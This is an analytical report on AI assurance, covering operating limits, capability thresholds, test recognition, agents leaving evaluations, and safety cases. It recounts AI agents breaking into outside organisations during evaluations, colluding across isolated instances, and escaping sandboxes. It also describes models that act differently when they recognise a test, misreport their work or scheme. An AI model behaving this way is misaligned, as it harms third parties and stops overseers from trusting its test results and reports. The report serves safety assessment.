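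A large fleet can test a new release fairly quickly for some kinds of crash. At the time of the earlier report, Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. Human drivers in its cities have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, a release would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers. The whole fleet could drive that far in under four weeks. For deaths, the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would take more than a year.

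A company that puts an unproven release on every car at once exposes all its passengers to any new fault. If it starts with a tenth of the fleet, fewer people are at risk, but driving 14 million miles takes ten times as long, about 36 weeks. Tracking more frequent events, such as hard braking or near misses, would give an earlier warning, provided the company has shown that they rise and fall with serious crashes.

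The company can also replay recorded situations in a simulator before it releases anything. Replaying the school bus cases would show whether an old mistake had come back, but it could miss new mistakes in situations that nobody had recorded. Ullrich and colleagues describe two options for when monitoring shows that an assumption behind the approval no longer holds: narrow the system's scope until the assumption holds again, or change the system. Narrowing is usually the safer immediate response, because a hurried update creates another new version with no track record. The company can keep its cars away from schools at the start and end of the school day while it works on a fix.

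## Setting operating limits for a general-purpose system

A driverless taxi company can keep its cars away from schools because it knows where the schools are and when they are open. It is harder to limit the scope of a large language model. Within a minute, the same model may explain a homework problem, summarise a contract and repair a company's website for three unrelated users. Its developer chose none of those tasks, so it isn't obvious that the model can have an operational design domain (ODD).

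### Khlaaf's argument for an ODD

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that general models need an operational design domain (ODD) and that nobody can assess their risks without one. A risk assessment starts from hazards, the conditions that can lead to harm, and estimates how severe and how likely each one is. Both depend on how the model is used. A made-up drug dose is harmless in a detective story but could kill a patient if a nurse follows it. Without a stated use, the assessor would have to repeat the assessment for every possible application, which Khlaaf calls intractable.

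She points to aviation, where an authority certifies a particular design against particular requirements and has no method for approving a "generic" vehicle. She considers it just as unproductive to assume that someone must first evaluate a general model for every conceivable task.

Khlaaf also objects to borrowing methods from hardware safety. Engineers who analyse a machine part by part rely on measured failure rates. Relays wear out at random, so their maker can test a thousand of them and report their average lifespan. Software fails systematically, because every copy contains the same fault until someone changes the design. This is why Ariane 5's backup unit failed in the same way as the main one. An analysis of parts also misses harm that arises when every part works as intended. Machine learning adds a further difficulty, because the design determines how a model learns but not what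 it learns.

Language models often give different answers to the same question, so an assessor can measure a failure rate. But that rate applies only to one mix of questions, just as the shuttle's failure rate applied only to the dry town. To use it, the assessor still has to know what people will ask.

Khlaaf's ODD has five categories. The right-hand column shows how she fills them in for a network that looks for skin cancer and was trained on too few pictures of darker skin.

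| Category | What the assessor records | Skin cancer example |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field in which people use the system | Human health |
| Users and agents | The people who use, train, supervise or appear in it | End user |
| Vector | The part or interface through which the harm arises | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age or disability that may expose a group to harm | Race |
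| Assets | What an organisation could lose or expose | Data |

The assessor asks what could go wrong in each combination of the categories. Khlaaf's basic lists contain 17 fields of application, eight kinds of people, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset. That makes about 18,000 combinations before counting the vectors. Deciding on one application first reduces the number to about 1,060, and the assessor can dismiss most of those quickly.

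The scheme is better at finding hazards than at setting limits. It has no measurable limits like "rain up to 5 millimetres an hour," and Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihoods to future research. Shakeri's objection to the vehicle standards applies here too, since classifying everything that might matter does not define the ODD of one system. The scheme also has no separate category for what a system is allowed to do. This omission mattered less in early 2023, when most language models only produced text, but limits on permitted actions may be the most important ones for a model that can operate a computer.

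### One model in two products

Suppose an insurer and a software company use the same language model. The insurer's program gives it a claim file and asks for a draft letter. The software company asks it to fix bugs, and gives it a network connection and a shell, which lets it run commands on a computer. Each company could write down operating limits that someone else can check.

| Limit | Insurance letters | Coding agent |
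|---|---|---|
| Task | Draft replies to household claims, in English, up to one page | Fix bugs from a list, in one program |
| Users | Trained claims staff | The company's programmers |
| Input | One claim file and the policy | The code, error logs and pages from 20 listed websites |
| Actions | None, since it can only return text | Commands on one isolated computer, for up to two hours |
| Assets within reach | One customer's file | A copy of the code, without passwords or customer data |
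| Human check | A member of staff reads every letter before it goes out | A programmer reads the finished change, but not each command |
| Excluded | Refusing a claim, giving medical or legal advice | Publishing software, changing its own permissions, contacting unlisted systems |
| Safe state | Nobody sends the letter | The company halts the agent and restores the saved copy |

So a system without a fixed purpose can have an ODD, as long as the ODD is defined for the product and not for the model. The letter program's ODD is easier to enforce than the coding agent's, because the program has no tools and can't act outside its limits whatever text it produces. The coding agent stays inside its limits only while the isolation works. Its safe state is also weaker, because halting it doesn't undo a message it has already sent.

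The human check makes a large difference too. Suppose one output in 1,000 is harmful in both products. If the claims staff catch 19 out of 20 bad letters, one letter in 20,000 does harm. If the agent issues 200 commands per job and nobody reads them individually, about 18% of jobs will include at least one harmful command. (This assumes that the errors are independent. It also assumes that the two rates are equal, which no assessor should accept without testing.)

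If the insurer has already tested its product, the software company might ask which results it can reuse.

| Result for the letter program | Does it count for the coding agent? |
|---|---|
| The model is the exact version the developer tested | Yes, if the software company uses that version too |
| 99% of letters state the policy terms correctly | No, because the task and the material are different |
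| Claimants of different ethnic origins receive equally favourable letters | Hardly, because the agent doesn't write to claimants |
| The model refuses to write threatening letters | In part, but harmful commands need their own test |
| The model ignores instructions that a claimant has hidden in a letter | In part, but web pages offer many more places to hide them |
| Staff catch 95% of bad letters | No, because nobody checks each command |

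The insurer could reuse somewhat more of the software company's results. For example, hidden instructions are probably a harder problem for the agent than for the letter program, so a good result for the agent would be some evidence that the letter program can handle them too.

Developers already test these uses separately. Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with each of its Claude models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports separate tests of resistance to hidden instructions for coding, computer use and web browsing. A model's results can differ between uses. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model was only slightly less likely than its predecessor to respond harmlessly to single harmful requests. But when Anthropic tested the model as an agent, without the extra safeguards used in Anthropic's products,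 it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of all the models compared. An assessor who had seen only the chat result would have had little warning of the low refusal rate.

### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

The main alternative to listing uses tries to show that a model cannot cause a particular catastrophe in any setting, even if someone wants it to. The developer defines a dangerous level of capability, tests the model without its safeguards, and checks whether it falls below that level. If it does, the result applies to every user, including those nobody anticipated.

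This would be a big gain, because the assessor wouldn't need to know the TOD. But the result covers only the harms on the developer's list. A model that can't help build a weapon may still send an insured family the wrong letter, so even a perfect capability result doesn't replace the product's ODD. The result also has to rest on tests that bring out the model's full capability, which is a problem for the safety case.

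The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities stops working once the model is capable enough. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. For known weapons, Anthropic therefore has to rely on safeguards.

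A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as the company's first model to reach Critical. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), two more followed in November, although neither solved any of the 15 hardest challenges in one set of tests.

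After a model crosses a threshold, the setting in which it is used matters again. OpenAI gave the November models stricter default limits on risky requests, and conceded that these limits hinder some legitimate security research. Anthropic releases one set of weights under two names. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone may use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A rule about who may use a model and what it may help them do is an operating limit, even if the developer doesn't call it one. thezvi's *Claude Mythos* describes how Anthropic used the simplest limit in April, when it at first withheld an earlier Mythos model from the public because of what attackers could do with it.

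Measurement can also fail before a model clearly crosses a threshold. A test that a model has nearly maxed out, for example, can no longer show how far the model is from danger. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safety training could run a covert influence campaign. The model's score fell in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed to have reached its ceiling and the people being influenced were simulated.

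The other measures don't always agree either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes results from a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2 in which no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Yet graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, while their equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. The blogger agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but wants Anthropic to say what result would have met the threshold.

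He is more critical of its decision on automated AI research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had just estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Anthropic's September card had used a sustained doubling as its threshold. METR's estimate doesn't settle the matter, because it concerned a different internal model of roughly similar ability, but its range includes values above two, so Anthropic couldn't confidently claim to be below the threshold. The thresholds also change, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated ones for both AI research and new weapons.

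### Models that recognise a test

Both approaches depend on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use. Product testers can usually take this for granted because a product such as a valve cannot detect that it is being tested, but a language model's input often contains clues that distinguish a test from real use. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested, including during a test for political flattery that the evaluators called somewhat clumsy.

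*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from ordinary use. Each model read 746 records of conversations and computer work, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether someone needed the result for a real task. The researchers then calculated how often a model rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

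These figures measure what the models can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what the models notice unprompted, assuming the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The real records also came from public collections that may not resemble any company's traffic. Even so, the researchers conclude that results from a recognisable test are only conditionally valid, and that a safety case has to allow for the model behaving differently in use.

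Disguising tests better may not help for long. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) finds that small models tend to react to a test's format, while larger ones draw more on its context. A tester can easily remove multiple-choice answers, but it is much harder to invent a company whose emails, files and deadlines are consistent. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal signals of all six models studied. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 models, adds that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of evaluation awareness was measured.

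There is some evidence that recognising a test affects how a model behaves. In an OpenAI study described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings while they worked, then looked at comparable cases from real programming sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, which is the opposite of the common fear that a model behaves well in tests and badly afterwards. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and in 5% to 24% of real ones.

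The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting planted instructions, it succeeded only 23% of the time, perhaps because it treated the warning as a trick. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and the sample was small, with six models from one company. But if test scores can be either too high or too low, an assessor can't correct them by adding a safety margin to every score.

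By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure would normally support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Suppose, though, that the model recognised 70% of them as tests but mistakes only 10% of real tasks for tests. Only 900 of the results then apply to tasks it takes to be real. The failure rate on those tasks could be as high as 1 in 300, and they make up 90% of its real work, so the bound for real use weakens to about 1 in 330. If the model had recognised every test, the record would set almost no limit on its failures in use.

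Nobody knows these percentages exactly, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic also examines internal signals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the audit records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous. An assessor needs that estimate most, because without it she can't tell in which direction to adjust the audit's results.

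### Models that leave the test

Product testers also assume that whatever happens during a test stays in the laboratory. In 2026, that assumption failed at two major developers.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

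At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. In its system card that month, it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after these disclosures.

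The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, evaluated GPT-6 Astra on simulated targets before its release, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

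After these incidents, an assessor has to treat a test of an agent as a deployment, with written limits, someone to check that they hold, and monitoring that can stop the test. Staged approval normally begins in the laboratory because failures do little harm there. This works for a drone's software in a simulator, but a coding agent may have the same tools in a test as in service, with fewer safeguards. The order of events at Hugging Face also suggests that a developer can't assume it will be the first to notice a problem.

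The incidents also weaken the test results. If agents can learn how a test scores them, a high score may reflect that knowledge instead of the skill or restraint the test was meant to measure. If the setup differs from its description, the results apply to the actual setup, not the described one. Li and colleagues also mention that a model may behave badly because it recognises a simulation and expects no consequences. If the simulation were connected to the outside world, that behaviour would have real consequences.

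Later models have done much better in one relevant test. Anthropic placed them in a deliberately weakened enclosure and ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the enclosure in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to tests. Even 3.1% is about 56 scenarios, which is too many to rely on the model to stay inside a weak enclosure.

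OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own evidence. Six days after releasing Astra, it revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Certifying the product instead of the model

Someone could still object that few people deploy a general-purpose model in its general form. The insurer deploys a program that writes letters, and a regulator can certify that program much as it would any other narrow product. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) takes this approach, looking for the risks relevant to each use because general lists of AI risks don't show which ones apply. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) also distinguishes the developers of a model from the companies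 that build finished products on it, though it mainly addresses the developers.

This is a good answer for the letter program. The insurer's staff read every letter, the program can't act, and real claim files make realistic tests, so the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. The answer is weaker for the coding agent, because a "narrow" task that includes a shell and a network still gives the model a wide range of possible actions. Letting the letter program send letters and issue payments would make it less narrow too.

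When the developer replaces a shared model, every product built on it changes, including products whose own code hasn't been touched in a year. The new model may be better on average but worse at what one product needs. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The software company should worry about that, because its programmers rely on the agent's report. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to make false claims when instructed to and when the harm seemed low. That matters more to the insurer, whose customers may act on a false statement about their policy.

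Suppose 500 approved products use the same model, and an update has a 1% chance of breaking each one. On average, five would break, and if the breakages were independent, the chance that none did would be less than 1%. They may well not be independent, since one new fault could affect every product that depends on the same skill on the same day. A fix from the developer could also reach all the products at once, but some would need the old behaviour back.

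The product may use more than one model. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Anthropic answers with the older Opus 4.8 if the request is about cybersecurity and with Opus 5 if it is about biology. A coding agent that tries to repair a security flaw could therefore continue with a model that the software company never tested. An update can also change how often the model switches, since Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early use.

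A certifier could require each company to name the exact model version it uses, including any substitutes, and to rerun its own tests before switching. This is similar to the FDA's change control plans, except that here the company making the product doesn't control the change. Developers may also not leave enough time for testing. Fable 5.2 arrived ten weeks after Fable 5.1. At that pace, an insurer that needs three weeks to test each new version would spend nearly a third of the year testing, and it could keep using the old version during testing only if the developer still offered it.

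## Writing a safety case for a general-purpose model

An insurer that has retested its letter program on a new model still has to explain why the results show that the program is safe enough to use. Engineers in older industries write such explanations as safety cases. Several AI developers now want to write safety cases for their models, which is harder because a developer doesn't know what its customers will build with the model.

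### From hazards to an argument

Most of the work in a safety case comes before the argument, when engineers describe the system and its setting and list what could go wrong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) distinguishes a hazard from a hazardous event, which can cause harm. At a level crossing, for example, the moving train is a hazard, and a barrier that lifts too early is a hazardous event.

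Engineers first try to remove each hazard, for example by replacing a railway crossing with a bridge. If they can't, they make the event less likely or less harmful. Some risk always remains, and a named risk owner has to accept it or pay for further measures. British regulators expect the owner to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The owner may stop adding measures when the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A railway might reject the bridge as too expensive for a farm track but still have to fit a second warning light.

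The team records the hazards and the measures against them in a hazard log, then builds the argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common notation with three elements. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is something like a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here is a much simplified example for a hypothetical crossing controller.

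| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The controller keeps the risk of a train hitting a road vehicle acceptably low on this line |
| Argument | The controller can cause a collision only by raising the barriers too early or by letting a train through before they are down |
| Sub-claim 1 | The barriers stay down until the train has passed |
| Evidence for 1 | A check of the controller's logic, and 5,000 passages in which the detector never lost a train |
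| Sub-claim 2 | No train gets a green signal unless the barriers are down, even after a fault |
| Evidence for 2 | Tests in which engineers cut the power and disconnected parts, and the signal stayed red |

A reviewer could accept all the evidence and still reject the case. For example, a car might be trapped between lowered barriers, a third cause of collision that the argument doesn't cover. The detector may also depend on the train's wheels making electrical contact with the rails, which rust can prevent. If the 5,000 passages took place on a busy line with clean rails, they are weak evidence of how the detector would perform on a quiet branch line.

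The case begins during design and lasts until the system is retired. If the railway introduces lighter trains, or the detector fails to detect one, the engineers have to reopen the first sub-claim. British nuclear engineering formally adopted safety cases in 1965. By 2014, about three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case written in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which presents the argument as a diagram.

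Widespread use doesn't prove that the method works. An RAF Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who wrote the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. They treated the case as paperwork and left about 40% of the hazards open. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents like this, which only confirm a decision already made.

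### How the method reached AI developers

Two works from 2024 started most of the discussion about safety cases for AI. In one of them, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) recommended that developers begin writing and sharing safety cases, build up the staff to review them, and commit to using them in future deployment decisions. They also suggested that governments consider using safety cases to check compliance with future regulation.

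*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, sets out the kinds of argument a developer could make. The developer could argue that the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it from causing one, or that it would behave well even where it could do harm. For models too advanced for people to judge, the developer might rely on the advice of other AI systems that have earned trust.

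The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme in 2024, and its researchers Hilton, Buhl and colleagues set out many of the open problems in 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks, while OpenAI used different names for some of the same work. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one report on what a model can do and another on the safeguards. An internal group reviews both, assesses the residual risk, and advises OpenAI's leaders on whether to deploy the model.

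According to Lee and colleagues, classical safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, a stable design and known ways of failing. They acknowledge that engineers already deal with uncertain probabilities, human operators and conditions that drift. The biggest difference with a general-purpose model is that developers discover its abilities after training it. A railway's hazard log may be incomplete, but rephrasing a request can reveal a new ability in a model, which doesn't happen with a crossing controller.

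### The cyber inability argument

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) published a template for arguing that a model lacks the abilities that would make the risk from cyberattacks unacceptable. The argument starts from that claim and works down to test results.

The developer first writes risk models, which describe who might attack whom and how the AI would help. For example, an unskilled criminal might use the AI to break into a hospital's network. For each risk model, the developer chooses proxy tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as breaking into a practice network with known flaws. It then sets the test conditions, including the AI's tools, the time allowed and whether a person may help. Finally, it runs the tests and uses the results to argue for the top claim.

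The proxy task has to be easier than the attack it represents. If the model can't break into a practice network with old, well-known flaws, it probably can't break into a well-defended hospital network. If the proxy task were harder than the real attack, the model could fail the task and still be able to carry out the attack. The testers also have to bring out the model's full ability, since a criminal may find a better prompt than they did.

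Suppose the model fails all of 100 attempts at the proxy task. By the rule of three, its chance of success could still be as high as 3% per attempt, and an attacker who could make 1,000 independent attempts at that rate would almost certainly succeed. To show with 95% confidence that such an attacker has less than a 5% chance of succeeding even once, the developer would need roughly 58,000 attempts without a success. The developer would usually learn more by looking at how the model failed, because a model that never gets past the second of ten steps is further from success than one that keeps failing at the last.

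The top claim then depends on at least four judgments: that the risk models cover the serious attacks, that the proxy tasks are easier than those attacks, that the testers brought out the model's full ability, and that the results are reliable. If an assessor is 90% sure of each and her doubts are unrelated, she can be only about 66% sure that all four are correct.

Feakins and colleagues criticise the template for supporting the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. The developer would have to justify these judgments in that missing argument. Also, no set of tests can show that a system poses "no risk".

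Lee and colleagues credit the template with making tests of a model's abilities central to the case, because nobody can prove those abilities from the design. This is a real adaptation of the older method, but it suits only models that fail the tests by a wide margin.

### What AI developers left out

Feakins and colleagues question whether the success of safety cases in other industries is a reason to trust them for AI. AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing out that nuclear power and aviation use them. This reasoning works only if AI researchers also adopt the practices that make safety cases useful in those industries.

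In the AI work they reviewed, safety cases mostly concern the decision to deploy a finished model. Clymer and colleagues, for example, write about a particular "deployment window". The developer tests the model, finds nothing unacceptable and concludes that it is safe to release. Aircraft engine makers test their products too, including by simulating bird strikes, but their case for an engine's safety also rests on decisions they made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm.

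The equivalent decisions for a language model include what to remove from the training data, which behaviour to reward and whether to use a design whose reasoning people can't read. An assessor who sees only the finished model may be unable to reconstruct these decisions. For instance, if the developer penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, the model may have learned to leave them out, and its written reasoning would then look harmless even if its intentions were not.

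AI safety cases also cover hazards thinly, usually starting from dangerous abilities and very large harms. Clymer and colleagues set the threshold at billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that has learned a slightly wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause a billion dollars of damage, or only if it is also deliberately deceptive. Someone has to decide, and it shouldn't necessarily be the developer.

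Hilton and colleagues come closer to the older practice because they discuss risk assessment and steps before deployment. But Feakins and colleagues object that Hilton's group treats arguments about an organisation's culture as relevant mainly to less capable systems. A safe organisation seems, if anything, more important when nobody fully understands what it is building. Feakins and colleagues also object to a separate safety case for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next.

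This criticism is largely right about where the work should begin. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, a danger that a safety case covering only release to customers would not have addressed. The criticism is less convincing as a reason to reject everything written so far, because a good inability test is still useful evidence, and an explicit argument helps reviewers find mistakes even if the developer starts writing it too late. Feakins and colleagues themselves accept that the tests in this literature could form an important part of a fuller safety evaluation.

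### Their worked case

To illustrate a fuller safety case, Feakins and colleagues start from the top goal that a frontier AI system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. Under it they put two hazardous events: the model helping someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well during training but would pursue different aims later.

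For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Each control is a goal that needs evidence, which the paper takes from existing research. This layout makes it harder to rely on a single pre-release test, because an empty development branch would be obvious in the diagram.

A general-purpose model can learn about weapons from its training data, which is too large for the developer to remove everything relevant. The developer trains the model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it refuse more harmful requests but not all of them, so some residual risk remains. The developer can then add deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Training on people's ratings can also make a model flatter its users, and the risk owner has to decide whether to accept that side effect.

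The example shows how a measure against one hazard can create another, but it doesn't show how much risk remains. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, used deliberative alignment to reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1%. If a rate of 1% held in ordinary use, a million tasks would still include 10,000 cases of scheming. The real rate could be lower if the tests were much more tempting than ordinary tasks, or higher if the model behaved better because it recognised the tests. A risk owner can't decide whether to accept the residual risk without knowing more about the rate in ordinary use.

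Feakins and colleagues note that if a deployment had even a tiny chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of the harm would seem to be infinite. They suggest that ALARP can help, since it lets the owner weigh the cost of further measures against the benefit. But that comparison also requires a finite value for the harm, because no precaution that reduces the chance of an infinite harm can be disproportionately expensive. Regulators would instead have to set a maximum acceptable probability for the worst outcomes, and developers would still have to show that their deployments were below it.

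### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI has since proposed applying the method earlier, during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI accepts that it will be hard to make such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

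The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the proposed measures. The developer should check the training tasks for ways to earn a high score by cheating, and track how often the model recognises that it is being tested. Automated graders shouldn't have access to the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide what it is doing. The developer should let earlier versions of the model attack the enclosure to find gaps, and store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them. Live monitoring should be able to pause a run automatically.

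These measures address much of the criticism about the development process, and they produce evidence that nobody could collect from the finished model. But unlike the earlier work, the September guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

OpenAI described a wider process two months later in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company says it now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. During research it relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it can't yet fully rely on the model's alignment. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of containment. As a model gains wider access, its alignment and the controls around it matter more.

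The argument and the evidence therefore change at each stage. A record showing that a model never escaped a closed research system supports the claim that the system contained it. It gives much less support to the claim that the model will behave well on an employee's computer, where it has access to real files and tools. The change is like moving a train from a fenced metro to an open railway, but a model, unlike a train, might also have goals that favor escape.

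The claims can also depend on one another. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes four claims that Apollo Research will assess alongside OpenAI's own safety cases: training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers, strong tests don't provoke subversion, models haven't attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A clean record is good evidence that models haven't attempted subversion only if the developer has already established that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If a model made five attempts and the monitors had an independent 50% chance of catching each one, they would miss all five 3% of the time. With a 10% chance of catching each one, they would miss all five 59% of the time.

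### One-sided arguments

Even a safety case started early can be biased, because its writers set out to show that the system is safe. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (Greenblatt, 2025) raises this concern about how companies reason, and proposes that they gather and report evidence about the risks instead of arguing for a conclusion. In a risk report, a company can state that a monitor works badly without having to explain why the model is safe anyway.

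Feakins and colleagues reply that collecting evidence about risk is what a proper safety case should involve, and that Greenblatt is repeating a familiar criticism of bad ones. They describe the ideal fairly, but the Nimrod's safety case was biased towards the answer its authors expected, even though it came from an industry with all the right traditions. An AI company with a release date and competitors has at least as strong an incentive to produce a biased one.

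Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers also read a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that safety authorities have considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. This history is a reason for caution, but a second team arguing for danger might still help with AI, where the list of hazards is much less complete.

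OpenAI's September guidelines include a milder version of this idea. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi says they include written dissents and pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a run has gone wrong and explain how. The research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist must approve the run. He would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to object isn't concentrated at one level of management. He also wants an attempted breach to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it, which would give the company evidence about the model's behaviour before a safeguard fails.

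OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that bad test results can stop a release. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went beyond its assigned tasks more often. Researchers could measure both problems before release. It is harder to know whether a company would hold back a model because an important claim lacked evidence, if no test had gone wrong.

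A risk report can list ten serious dangers without stating which of them should prevent a release. The report could provide the evidence for and against safety, and a safety case could then explain why that evidence is or isn't good enough for a particular decision.

### One structure for narrow and general systems

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, one of the three critics, and colleagues at York had already proposed a structure that covers both narrow and general-purpose AI. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A safety case should consider safety alongside matters such as privacy and fairness, join technical arguments to social and ethical ones, and build on established practices, including attention to context and more demanding evidence for greater risks.

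This approach treats the model as one part of a system in a particular setting. For the insurer's letter program, a top claim about the whole service could rest on separate arguments about the staff who check the letters, the limits on the program and the model itself. A controller with no learned parts would need only the arguments about staff and limits. The coding agent would need the same kind of argument about the model as the letter program, plus a much stronger one about its tools.

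A common structure for safety cases could make some of the work reusable. The developer might supply its argument about the model and list the conditions under which the argument holds, for example that the product never runs commands without a human check. The insurer could use the argument if its product met those conditions, and the software company would see at once that its coding agent does not meet them.

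But even within one structure, the evidence for the two kinds of system differs in strength. The argument about the letter program's limits can rest on its lack of tools, while the argument about the model has to address behaviour that neither company has thought of yet. Improving the diagram doesn't provide evidence about that behaviour.

### Relying less on the model

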